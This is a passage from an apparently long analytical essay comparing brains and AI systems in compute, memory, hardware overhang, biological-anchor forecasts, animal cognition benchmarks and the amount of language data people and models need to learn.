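The conclusion that hardware is fast enough holds up well across Carlsmith's main range. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s, a dozen chips would match a brain's speed. At 10^21 FLOP/s, the conclusion fails for training, because the largest known training run would equal about five days of a brain's computation.

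The same four orders of magnitude matter much more in a forecast. Epoch AI finds that the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. At that pace, a 10,000-fold improvement takes 33 years, so a date predicted from the price of brain-equivalent hardware can be off by that much, even before considering algorithms.

On the central estimate, Grok 4's training used as much computation as 500 human brains do in 30 years, and the model still could not replace Patel's video editor. This suggests that present training methods use compute much less efficiently than brains do. But the comparison overstates the brain's advantage in some ways, because a language model learns more law, chemistry and foreign languages than any one person, and a baby's brain does not start from random numbers as a model does. People also learn from far less text,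 but that is a difference in data as well as in compute.

### Hardware overhang

In a hardware overhang, the potential impact of a newly found method depends on how many machines already exist. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, one of the largest, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Each H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, so the data centre could run about 700,000 systems at the brain's speed. Across Carlsmith's main range, it could run between 7,000 and 70 million. On the central estimate, the whole data centre at full speed could do the computation of a 30-year lifetime in 24 minutes.

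The 2021 post *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* predicts a slower transition. Once the mathematics of the brain's learning algorithm is public, it says, engineers will have the algorithm running at scale in under ten years. Within another ten, a start-up could afford to run it at a scale beyond the smartest person alive. That is slow if hardware is already plentiful, so the author presumably expected a lot of engineering, or much cheaper chips, to come first. Asked how certain these claims were, the author answered "at least 10%".

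One commenter argued that there is no overhang. A computer has about as many transistors as a brain has neurons, the commenter said, but each neuron has 1,000 to 100,000 synapses, while a transistor connects to perhaps ten others. This comparison leaves out speed. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, while a typical neuron fires about once a second at most. Carlsmith's estimate includes the synapses and is still within reach of a single chip.

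### Memory and bandwidth

Synapses are a more serious problem for storage than for speed. Moravec assumed that each synapse holds about one byte, so 10^14 synapses would need 100 terabytes. A B200 has 180 gigabytes of fast memory. On these figures, storing one brain's synapses would take about 560 chips, even though a single chip has the speed of nine brains. With 10^15 synapses, it would take ten times as many chips.

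A computer also has to move data from memory to the circuits that calculate, whereas the brain stores and processes information in the same place. A B200 can read 8 terabytes per second, or its whole memory about 44 times a second. That is plenty if each synapse needs updating only when a spike arrives, around once a second or less, but far too slow if an accurate model has to update every synapse a thousand times a second. Carlsmith cites such constant updating as one reason the true requirement could exceed 10^17 FLOP per second.

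The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed about 10,000 terabytes to store the synapses in a brain simulation, as Carlsmith recounts. He did not have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. The time it takes to read parameters from memory similarly limits how fast language models can produce text. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that compares chips by memory and communication as well as FLOP per second, according to its *Our latest work*.

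At the scale of a data centre, memory weakens the case for an overhang but doesn't remove it. If New Carlisle had an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory for each of its 700,000 chip-equivalents, it could store about 560 brains at 100 terabytes each. It could run many more than 560 copies of one system, because identical copies can share stored parameters, as copies of today's models do. But if each copy kept learning from its own experience, it would need memory for its own changes. Continual learning, the ability critics most often call missing, might therefore need much more memory than the FLOP comparison suggests.

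People who believe in scale can also appeal to memory, arguing that present networks may be too small. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters, a tenth to a hundredth of the number of synapses in a brain, and expects 240 trillion by 2028. This explanation assumes that a parameter does roughly the work of a synapse, but nobody knows whether it does. If models generally failed to improve as they passed the brain's synapse count, that would count against the explanation.

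### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for "transformative AI" built on the work of Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. The method takes an amount of computation from biology, called an anchor, and treats it as a guide to how much compute it would take to train such a system. It then projects when that much will be affordable, given trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms. Cotra used several anchors, of three main kinds:

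- A lifetime anchor starts from the calculation a human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP.
- A neural network anchor imagines a network that does about as much calculation per second as the brain, then uses results from existing networks to estimate how much training one of that size would need.
- An evolution anchor adds up the calculation done by all animals with neurons, from the earliest to modern humans. Cotra put this at about 10^41 FLOP.

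The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written as a series of imaginary arguments with forecasters. The first is with Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* projected human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that a machine would use compute differently from a brain or natural selection, so knowing how much they used reveals little about how much the machine will need or when someone will build it.

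Chess illustrates the objection. Moravec saw Deep Blue as support for his retina-based estimate of the brain's speed. The computer ran at about a thirtieth of that speed, and it seemed plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Yet by 2009 a program on a mobile phone was playing at grandmaster level. Deep Blue needed its speed because of the method it used to play chess, and a better method needed far less.

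Defenders of the anchors replied that the anchors were meant to put limits on the date, and that using them did not require assuming AI would work like a brain. If researchers find something better than today's methods, they argued, AI should arrive sooner than the forecast. Yudkowsky rejected even this, because a developer who does not know how to build the system might waste far more compute than biology used.

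The objection is stronger against forecasts than against the hardware overhang argument. To predict a date, Cotra needed to know roughly how much compute a future method would take. The overhang argument only requires that some method works with no more compute than the brain uses, and an algorithm that needs even less would make the overhang larger. However, the brain's example does not show that human researchers are close to finding such a method.

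Cotra moved the forecast to 2040 in 2022, and Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that most of the disputed assumptions have held up but that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". In reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that estimating the compute required was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It notes that Kokotajlo praised the model but replaced its biological figures with other estimates. It seems fair to credit the model but not its biological figures, since steady growth in compute turned out to be a good guide to progress and does not depend on brains.

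### Evolution's search and the cost of discovery

A lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP leaves out the evolution that produced the newborn brain. If developers had to repeat the evolution of animals, today's hardware would fall far short. Grok 4's training used about one part in 200 trillion of the estimated 10^41 FLOP required. Critics have revised that total, but an estimate based on the calories animals consumed still gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP.

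Developers probably do not have to repeat evolution. Natural selection got little information from each animal beyond whether it survived and reproduced, and most of the time intelligence was not what was being selected for. Training a neural network gets much more information from each example, because it calculates how every parameter should change to reduce the error.

The genome that evolution's search produced is also small. Moravec points out that people have 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genome, under a gigabyte. That is far too little to specify 10^14 synapses one by one, so the genome must rely largely on general rules for growing a brain and letting it learn. This supports the view that a fairly compact method exists, but a few billion bits would hold thousands of scientific papers, so the method may not fit in a handful of them.

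Even without evolution, finding an algorithm takes more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Developers also rarely get a method right on the first attempt, which is why AI companies spend heavily on experiments, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes.

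Suppose a research team had to test 10,000 candidate algorithms, and could only test each one by training it for the equivalent of a human lifetime. On Carlsmith's central estimate, that would take 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times Grok 4's training, and New Carlisle could do it in under six months at full speed. If the brain instead performs 10^17 FLOP per second, the same search would take 45 years, even though a dozen chips would be fast enough to run the algorithm it found. Small trials might identify promising candidates with much less computation, but only if an algorithm that works at full size also shows its advantage at a small size.

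## What animals can do, and what comparing them with AI shows

The case for a missing algorithm is easier to judge with smaller brains, because the wide range of estimates for the brain's computing power matters less. A cat has about 1.2 billion neurons, roughly a seventieth of the human number, and a honeybee has about a million. Scaling Carlsmith's main range down in proportion for a cat gives 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP per second, and a single Nvidia B200 chip is fast enough for even the top of that range. If nobody can build a machine with the abilities of a cat, slow hardware is unlikely to be the reason.

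Forecasters also use animals to check their assumptions. Cotra's forecast assumed that a network calculating about as fast as a brain could do roughly what the brain does. Nobody can test this for human brains until a machine matches people, but researchers can already compare networks with bees and mice.

### Moravec's paradox and LeCun's cat

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, while engineers struggled to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had something like a billion years to get better at sensing, moving and staying alive, and large parts of the human brain now do this work unconsciously. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it and engineers have less to match.

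The explanation fits the history of AI only roughly. Vision is hundreds of millions of years older than mathematical proof, yet networks became good at recognising photographs in the 2010s, well before they could prove difficult theorems. The supply of training data seems to predict the order in which AI gained skills at least as well, since researchers had millions of labelled photographs and no comparable data for walking.

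Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, has often said that the best AI systems lack things a house cat has: an understanding of how the physical world behaves, a lasting memory and some ability to plan. Much of this depends on a world model, an internal picture of the surroundings in which an animal can try out an action before taking it. The psychologist Edward Tolman found evidence of world models in rats, which learned a maze and then took shortcuts they had never walked (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). LeCun holds that models that produce text one piece at a time inherently lack a world model, and he has proposed a different architecture.

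Results from 2026 cast doubt on the words "in principle". GPT-6 Astra made its own notation for each game in ARC-AGI-3, and its play looks like planning with an internal model, though only of a small grid with fixed rules. A cat jumping onto a crowded shelf has to judge distance, grip and balance in a fraction of a second, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

### Bees and an image classifier

Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested Cotra's assumption on honeybees in a study posted to the forum LessWrong under the username guicost. The task was few-shot image classification, which means sorting pictures into categories after seeing one or a few examples of each.

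The bee results came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang, Srinivasan and colleagues. A bee flew into a maze past a sample picture, which showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape. Further in, it saw four pictures, and a tube beside the matching one led to sugar water. The bees practised for three days, with about 80 rewarded visits each, finding an exact copy of the sample among four training pictures. The experimenters then used new pictures, and the correct choice was a different image of the same kind of thing as the sample. The bees chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing, although nobody had trained them to match by category. They had done no better with exact copies. Shor suspects their eyesight limited them, because each picture probably looked to them like an image of only 20 by 20 pixels.

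To compare the bees with AI, Shor used a network that sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into five categories after seeing one example of each. It was right 72.8 percent of the time. Shor estimated that the bees' 60 percent with four options would correspond to about 55 percent with five. Shor chose this network because it was the least accurate on a public leaderboard, and so the closest to the bees.

Classifying one picture takes the network about 2 × 10^7 FLOP. Shor estimated the bee's figure with Carlsmith's method:

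- A bee has about 10^9 synapses. At 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike, they account for 3 × 10^9 FLOP per second.
- Its million neurons each need about 10^4 FLOP per second to determine when to fire, which adds 10^10.
- About a third of its neurons are in the mushroom bodies, which handle much of its learning and visual processing. That leaves roughly 4 × 10^9 FLOP per second for the task.
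- If the bee takes five seconds to choose (a fairly arbitrary guess), one choice costs 2 × 10^10 FLOP.

By this count, the network used about a thousandth as much compute as the bee. But the bees needed far fewer examples. They had practised on four pictures, although they saw them many times, while the network could learn a category from a single picture only after training on tens of thousands of labelled pictures of other things. Shor adds that evolution might have given the bees some relevant knowledge in advance.

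Once trained, the artificial network did a similar job to the bee with a thousandth of the calculation, which counts against the idea that nature's algorithms need less computation to run. The bee's advantage was in learning, so if AI is missing an algorithm, this comparison suggests it is one for learning from little data.

Commenters on the post thought the factor of 1,000 favoured the network too much. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, pointed out that a bee also uses its visual system to detect movement and judge depth, and that it can probably handle a wider variety of images. A bee might also recognise the right picture but fly somewhere else. Shah guessed that a fair comparison would cut the factor to about 20. Another commenter objected that Shor had counted only the compute for classifying, when training takes most of a network's compute. In the network's favour,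 engineers can often cut the compute needed to run it by at least a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy.

When Shor put the thousandfold saving into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor recommended moving it only to 2045, which seems wise because Carlsmith's brain estimates could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction.

Bees may also get by with small brains because of how they move. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a 2025 computer model of the bee's visual system by HaDi MaBouDi, James Marshall and colleagues. The model's simulated neurons became tuned to particular directions and movements through exposure to images, without rewards. The model was much better at telling a plus sign from a multiplication sign, a task real bees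 had faced, when it copied the bees' habit of scanning only the lower half of each pattern. A small network of this kind could also recognise human faces.

A bee makes the problem easier by choosing where to look, before its brain has done much calculation. The network in Shor's study could not do this because it received a whole, fixed image. The Sheffield model is a good example of an efficient method that engineers could copy from nature. But it covers only pattern recognition, which artificial networks already do with little computation, and leaves out most of what a bee does with its million neurons.

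### Tests from animal psychology

Engineers built Shor's network only to classify images, a task that suits networks. Animal-AI, a simulated laboratory described in *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), gives machines the kinds of task that psychologists set for animals. The player controls a ball-sized creature in a fenced arena, sees through its eyes, and has to collect green and yellow spheres, which stand for food, before time runs out. The 900 test tasks come in ten levels, and the later ones are hard. In one level, food rolls out of sight behind an object, and the player has to realise that it still exists. In another, the player has to move a block to get the food.

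The first competition, in 2019, drew more than 60 entries, whose designers did not see the test tasks in advance. Researchers later gave 40 of the tasks to 59 children aged 6 to 10. The two best programs did worse than the children overall, though they were better at fetching food in an open arena and about as good at choosing between rewards. Both programs learned by reinforcement learning, one for 70 million time steps and the other for 20 million.

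Voudouris and colleagues then trained two well-known reinforcement-learning methods for 25 million steps, using one version of every test task. Dreamer-v3, which learns a world model and plans with it, would have come 25th out of 64. A program following a few hand-written rules, such as heading for visible food and turning when stuck, would have come 27th. The other method, PPO, would have come 61st, one place below a program that acted at random. Yet the competition's winner had used a customised version of PPO. The same basic learning algorithm could therefore finish first or near last, depending on how its designers adapted it and what they trained it on, so it is risky to blame a low score on the algorithm.

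In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the children's 40 tasks to three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, none of which had been trained for them. The models solved some of the simplest tasks and hardly any of the later ones. Children did better at every level, and showing the models a worked example made no notable difference.

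But the models had much clumsier controls than the children. A child steered continuously, while a model wrote a short script, such as a turn of 45 degrees followed by ten steps forward, and saw one new picture when the script finished. If it turned around in a single script, it could miss food lying to its side. The models often passed just beside the food and had to turn back, which used up some of the 30 scripts they were allowed per task. So the results don't show how much of the failure came from poor physical understanding and how much from the controls.

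Despite its name, the Animal-AI comparison used children, whereas the *Mouse vs. AI* competition used real mice (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025). Each mouse ran on a floating ball with its head fixed in place, while screens around it showed a virtual landscape of trees, shrubs and moving shadows. It had five seconds to reach a grey object that barely stood out from the background, and received a sip of water if it succeeded. The mice needed about 13 sessions to reach expert level, defined as success in 70 percent of a session's trials. At 150 to 300 trials per session, that is perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 trials, so mice do not always learn from a handful of examples.

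Competitors trained programs on the same landscape in clear conditions and in fog. The organisers then tested the programs in those conditions and with three visual disturbances that the competitors had not seen. Half the score was the average success rate across conditions, and half was the success rate in the worst one. At the start, the mice kept succeeding in difficult conditions where the organisers' own programs often failed. The organisers took this as a sign that artificial systems needed better built-in assumptions and better training.

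The winning entry, described in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026), averaged 96.8 percent, with 94 percent in the worst condition, without any radical new idea. Its network had only two image-processing layers and trained for about 1.75 million time steps. A 24-layer network averaged 81 percent, with 51 percent in the worst condition. Rescaling the incoming images to reduce the effect of changes in overall brightness raised the winning entry's worst result from 88 to 94 percent. These scores are higher than the 70 percent at which a mouse counted as an expert, although a mouse can fail because it is tired or no longer thirsty.

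A separate part of the competition measured how well a network's internal activity predicted the activity of neurons in the mice's visual cortex. The best entry scored only 0.15, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the small network that did so well at the task scored almost the same. Neural recordings are noisy, so nobody should expect a score near 1. Still, a program can apparently match a mouse at this task without working much like a mouse's brain, though the mouse can also do many other tasks that the program never learned.

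### Unfamiliar bodies and formats

A maze experiment shows how much a machine's performance depends on the information it receives. *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a study in which mice explored a branching maze in the dark and collected an average of 18.6 rewards in an hour. People who explored a virtual version, seeing only a step or two ahead, collected 16.4. The researchers then tested OpenAI's o1-mini and a small reinforcement-learning program, giving them only a description of what lay directly in front, behind, left and right. Neither found any rewards.

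When the researchers gave the reinforcement-learning program its coordinates and the direction it was facing, it found the best route after 100,000 steps, or about a minute on one chip. O1-mini collected a few rewards in 600 steps, still fewer than the average mouse or person in a similar time. A mouse can keep track of where it is by sensing its own movements, so the coordinates arguably gave the machines information the mice had from the start.

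The way information is presented can affect how well a language model performs, even when the information is much the same. In the simulated world of *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language models gathered two to three times as much energy when given coordinates as when given a map drawn in text characters.

The newest comparison uses such maps, yet the best models do well on it. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) converts nine classic rodent experiments into text. The models received general advice on strategy but had to discover the goal from rewards, much as a rat would. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7 percent of the time, compared with about 78.9 percent for rodents and 38 percent for random moves. In the radial arm maze, an animal has to visit the arms that contain food without returning to ones it has emptied. Rodents manage this about 70 percent of the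 time. No openly available model that Bugaud tested exceeded 10 percent, but Opus 4.7 scored 100 percent. Because all the models used the same short notepad, Bugaud concludes that transformers are not inherently unable to keep track of where they have been.

The leading models did badly at a task that rats learn easily. In the shuttle box, an animal hears a warning and has to move to the other compartment before it gets a shock. Most leading models succeeded 10 to 40 percent of the time. Rats reach about 70 percent, and one of the smaller models reached 95 percent. Bugaud suspects the leading models were too cautious about acting early on.

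The overall lead over rodents is less certain than it looks. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves and, for each task, counted a model's best result from three display formats. With the standard map alone, scores fall by about 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between about 72 and 82 percent, near the rodent figure. The map also marks the water maze's "hidden" platform with a visible symbol. But the comparison favors the rodents in one respect, because their figures describe animals that had already trained for several sessions, whereas the models were new to the tasks. One small model's score ranged from 20 to 57 percent depending on settings such as how many past moves it could see.

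Failure in an unfamiliar format is therefore weak evidence about a learning algorithm until someone has tried other formats. Likewise, a mouse could do nothing with Bugaud's text maps, but nobody would conclude that it cannot learn a maze.

### Innate wiring

Even a test with a fair format doesn't show how much an animal knew beforehand. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals owe most of their abilities to wiring they are born with, and relatively few to clever ways of learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches. They have had no time to learn these skills from experience, so the skills must come mostly from evolution.

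Evolution has to pass on the brain's wiring through the genome, but the human genome is far too small to list every connection. Identifying one of 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing where each of 10^14 synapses leads would take nearly 4 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (The roundworm *C. elegans* has so few neurons that its genome could list every connection.) Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it favours growth rules that work in many situations. He advises AI researchers to pay more attention to the structure a network starts with.

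If Zador is right, a kitten's quick learning is weak evidence that brains have a better learning algorithm, because evolution may already have done most of the learning. A language model's pretraining would then correspond to evolution and childhood combined, and the fair comparison for an animal's learning would be what a trained model can learn from examples in its prompt. Shor suspected the same about bees. On this view, AI might still be missing something important, namely a good starting structure.

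Some behaviour almost has to be innate. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) found that reinforcement-learning programs and a language model acted more recklessly than mice when they had to move around a predator. Mice probably inherit much of their caution, because a mouse that gets eaten can't learn from the mistake, whereas the programs had no evolutionary history to inherit caution from.

The head start that evolution gives an animal is hard to measure. Evolution used a vast amount of computation (10^41 FLOP on Cotra's estimate), but the genome it produced is under a gigabyte, while a network with 10 trillion parameters needs about 10,000 gigabytes at one byte each. People who believe AI is missing a learning algorithm can argue that such a small inheritance must leave the brain a great deal to learn during life. Zador's supporters can answer that even a short set of rules may give an animal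 a large advantage if finding it took an enormous search.

### The case for scale

Another biological finding gives some support to the view that bigger systems are enough. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brains into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. This method gave a count of about 86 billion neurons for the human brain, roughly what one would expect in a primate brain of its size, so in that respect the human brain is a larger version of an ordinary primate brain.

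The main parts of the human brain also exist in other mammals, and human ancestors had too little time to evolve a new design. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, therefore argued in 2022 that people became so capable because they had larger brains, a longer childhood and, eventually, language, which let each person learn from the experience of earlier generations. He concluded that if evolution got from apes to people mostly by adding neurons and training time, engineers might get from current neural networks to general intelligence in a similar way.

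Herculano-Houzel's finding supports a narrower claim, because it compares brains that already share a design. She also found that designs differ in how well they scale. Rodent neurons get larger as their number grows, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms, about 25 times as much as a human brain. The dispute is over whether today's networks scale more like primate brains or rodent brains. LeCun could even use the finding to support the cat argument, because if the general mammalian design is what matters, building something like a cat is the hard part and enlarging it is comparatively easy.

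Cannell's model puts animals and networks on a single scale. It predicts a system's general ability from its total training compute, which for an animal is the computation its brain does while growing up. For a honeybee, Cannell multiplies 10^9 synapses by 100 operations per second and by the 10^6 seconds it takes to mature, which gives 10^17. These are some of the results:

| Learner | Training compute (operations) |
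|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| DQN, which played Atari games | 4 × 10^15 |
| Honeybee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, which played Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |

The scale ranks the animals in a sensible order, and the networks too. It covers 14 orders of magnitude, so an error of ten or even a hundred times in one estimate would not change the general picture. Comparing animals with networks is much less reliable. Cannell places VPT somewhere between a cat and a raven, but VPT learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, and its skills, such as crafting a diamond pickaxe, hardly overlap with either animal's.

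The networks' order also doesn't show that compute caused the improvement. Between AlexNet and GPT-3, developers changed their methods and used far more data and compute, so a ranking by compute would match a ranking by ability even if new methods had caused much of the improvement. Among animals, the long-finned pilot whale is hard to fit into the model, because its cortex has about twice as many neurons as a human one. Cannell replies that it matures faster and that the open ocean offers few chances to use tools. That may well be true, but adding an explanation for one species makes the model less simple than it first appears.

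Cannell expected AI to become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, and put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75 percent. The largest training runs already use far more compute than the human figure, about 50 times as much for Grok 4, without producing general intelligence. That does not refute Cannell's model, which treats compute as a limit on what a system can achieve, and Cannell also expected that some new algorithms might be necessary. But as training runs grow, a shortage of training compute becomes a less convincing explanation for what machines still cannot do.

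## How much data people and machines need to learn

The largest training runs now use more computation than a human brain does in thirty years, yet people learn language from far fewer words. Models' poor sample efficiency is probably the most measurable sign of a missing algorithm, because researchers can count the words a child hears and the words in a model's training data. But the comparison depends heavily on what they count as data and what they expect the learner to be able to do afterwards.

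### Words and tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words by age 18, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. Patel estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

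A ratio of a million is the top of that range, since it requires training on 200 trillion tokens. Among openly released models, DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, according to the forum post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which gives ratios of 74,000 and 200,000. The ratio is larger if only the early years of childhood are counted. Children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, according to studies cited by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 800,000 times as much.

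*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition held in 2023, estimated a smaller gap of three to four orders of magnitude. The gap has grown since then because developers have collected more text, while children learn no faster than before. Its size therefore partly reflects how much text developers choose to use, which may be much more than a model needs for any particular ability.

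### Counting other kinds of experience

Children also learn by seeing, touching and moving. Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old's eyes have already delivered far more data than the largest text collections contain. The forum post corrects his arithmetic. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres carrying roughly 10 bits per second each, and the second eye adds only about 20 percent because the two views overlap. A 12-year-old's eyes have therefore sent the brain 2.4 × 10^15 bits over 2 × 10^8 waking seconds. At about 4 bits per token, the model's 40 trillion training tokens hold 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so on this count the child has received 15 times as much information.

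The table compares a model that trained on 40 trillion tokens with a person, under different ways of counting:

| What counts as the person's data | Amount | Model's data divided by the person's |
|---|---|---|
| Words by age 5 | 50 million tokens | 800,000 |
| Words by age 18 | 200 million tokens | 200,000 |
| The same, if the model reads 10 trillion tokens four times | 200 million tokens | 50,000 |
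| Words by age 18 plus the genome, treated as text | 1.7 billion tokens | 24,000 |
| All the senses by adulthood, on one of Patel's figures | 100 billion tokens | 400 |
| Raw visual information by age 12 | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 1/15 |

The third row relies on a finding that reading the same text up to four times helps almost as much as reading four times as much new text. People might also learn by replaying memories. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, objects in the comments on the post that someone replaying a memory pays little attention to the present, so replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it.

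In the genome row, 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each hold as much information as 1.5 billion tokens. This is a crude measure of inheritance, because a short learning rule could reduce the data needed by far more than its own length. Patel thinks that evolution supplied something like good training settings and goals, and that people still have to learn the equivalent of a model's parameters during their lives.

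The visual count is the easiest to challenge. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern Branwen points out that most sensory input is repetitive and predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. Patel and Byrnes add that people blind from birth are about as intelligent as everyone else. Vision is therefore unlikely to account for the gap, although a blind child still hears, touches and moves, and so learns from much more than words.

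### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge tests what a machine can learn from roughly as much language as a child hears. Since 2023, teams have trained models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The standard collection includes conversations with children, stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

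On ordinary grammar, a model trained on about as many words as a child hears scores nearly as well as an adult. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 round and is the best model in Bazin and colleagues' review, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent.

Some kinds of grammar are much harder for models. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front rather than the first. Models hardly beat chance at forming questions, and they did no better after training on 50 million words than on 10 million. Versions of GPT-2, an early language model, scored the same on BLiMP whether they had trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models learn differently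 from infants. The models also had an advantage, since most of them read their text three to ten times.

In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. Many teams tried presenting text in order of difficulty, but changes to the network or the training task worked better. Extra compute had reliably raised scores in the 2024 round, but it did not in either text-only track in 2025, after the organisers had limited models to about ten passes through the text.

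Adding images to the training text hasn't helped so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on both images and text outperformed the organisers' own models. This is only weak evidence against vision being the main reason children need so few words, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a child sees.

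*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of 8 September 2026, an autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine led the public leaderboard for models trained on 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in a year. It scored 42.25, against 41.80 for the next team. The score averages nine measures, two of which compare the model's behaviour with people's, so it isn't the percentage of language learned. The leading entries had learned a fair amount of grammar, scoring 67 to 73 percent on the BLiMP test, but almost nothing about how objects behave. They scored 36 to 41 percent on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5.

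The grammar result holds for French as well as English. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) found that a model trained only on a child-sized amount of French learned the language's grammar well.

### Fixed data and unlimited compute

AI companies may soon face a milder version of the BabyLM problem, because compute for pretraining is growing much faster than the supply of web text, which grows by only 3 percent a year. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore studied how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for a person's first 18 years.

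The usual remedies, training larger models or repeating the text more often, soon stopped working because the models memorised the text and their loss on new text rose. The lowest loss the researchers reached this way was about 3.75. They then strengthened weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its normal level. Loss then kept falling as models grew, and the trend pointed to 3.43 for an infinitely large model. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the projected limit to 3.17.

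A fall in loss from 3.75 to 3.17 means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises from 2.4 to 4.2 percent. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to achieve that. Part of this gain is an extrapolation to infinite size, but the best group that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text.

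Kim and colleagues found a larger gain when they trained an existing Llama model further on mathematics. Eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens, together averaged 40.6 percent on three tests. A single copy trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. They describe this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. Some of the improvement came from correcting poor settings. Updating the model after smaller batches of text raised a single model's score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

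Other methods create practice material from limited text. The forum post describes a 2025 technique in which a model learns to write one document from another on a related subject, then produces new documents for its own training. The technique achieved up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much distinct text would have given. In a 2026 experiment, researchers first trained a model on 160 million tokens of non-language patterns generated by simple rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and the patterns prepared it better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did.

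These results suggest that developers had not pursued easy ways to train with less data, probably because getting new text took less effort than using old text well. If people's advantage were only fivefold or twentyfold, known techniques might be enough to match it. Those techniques fall far short of a factor of 200,000, and nobody has shown that their gains multiply when combined.

### How much larger models would help

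Larger models usually learn more from each example, so the brain's greater size might partly explain why people need less data than machines, if a parameter is roughly equivalent to a synapse.

Patel argues that size can't explain much, using a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study:

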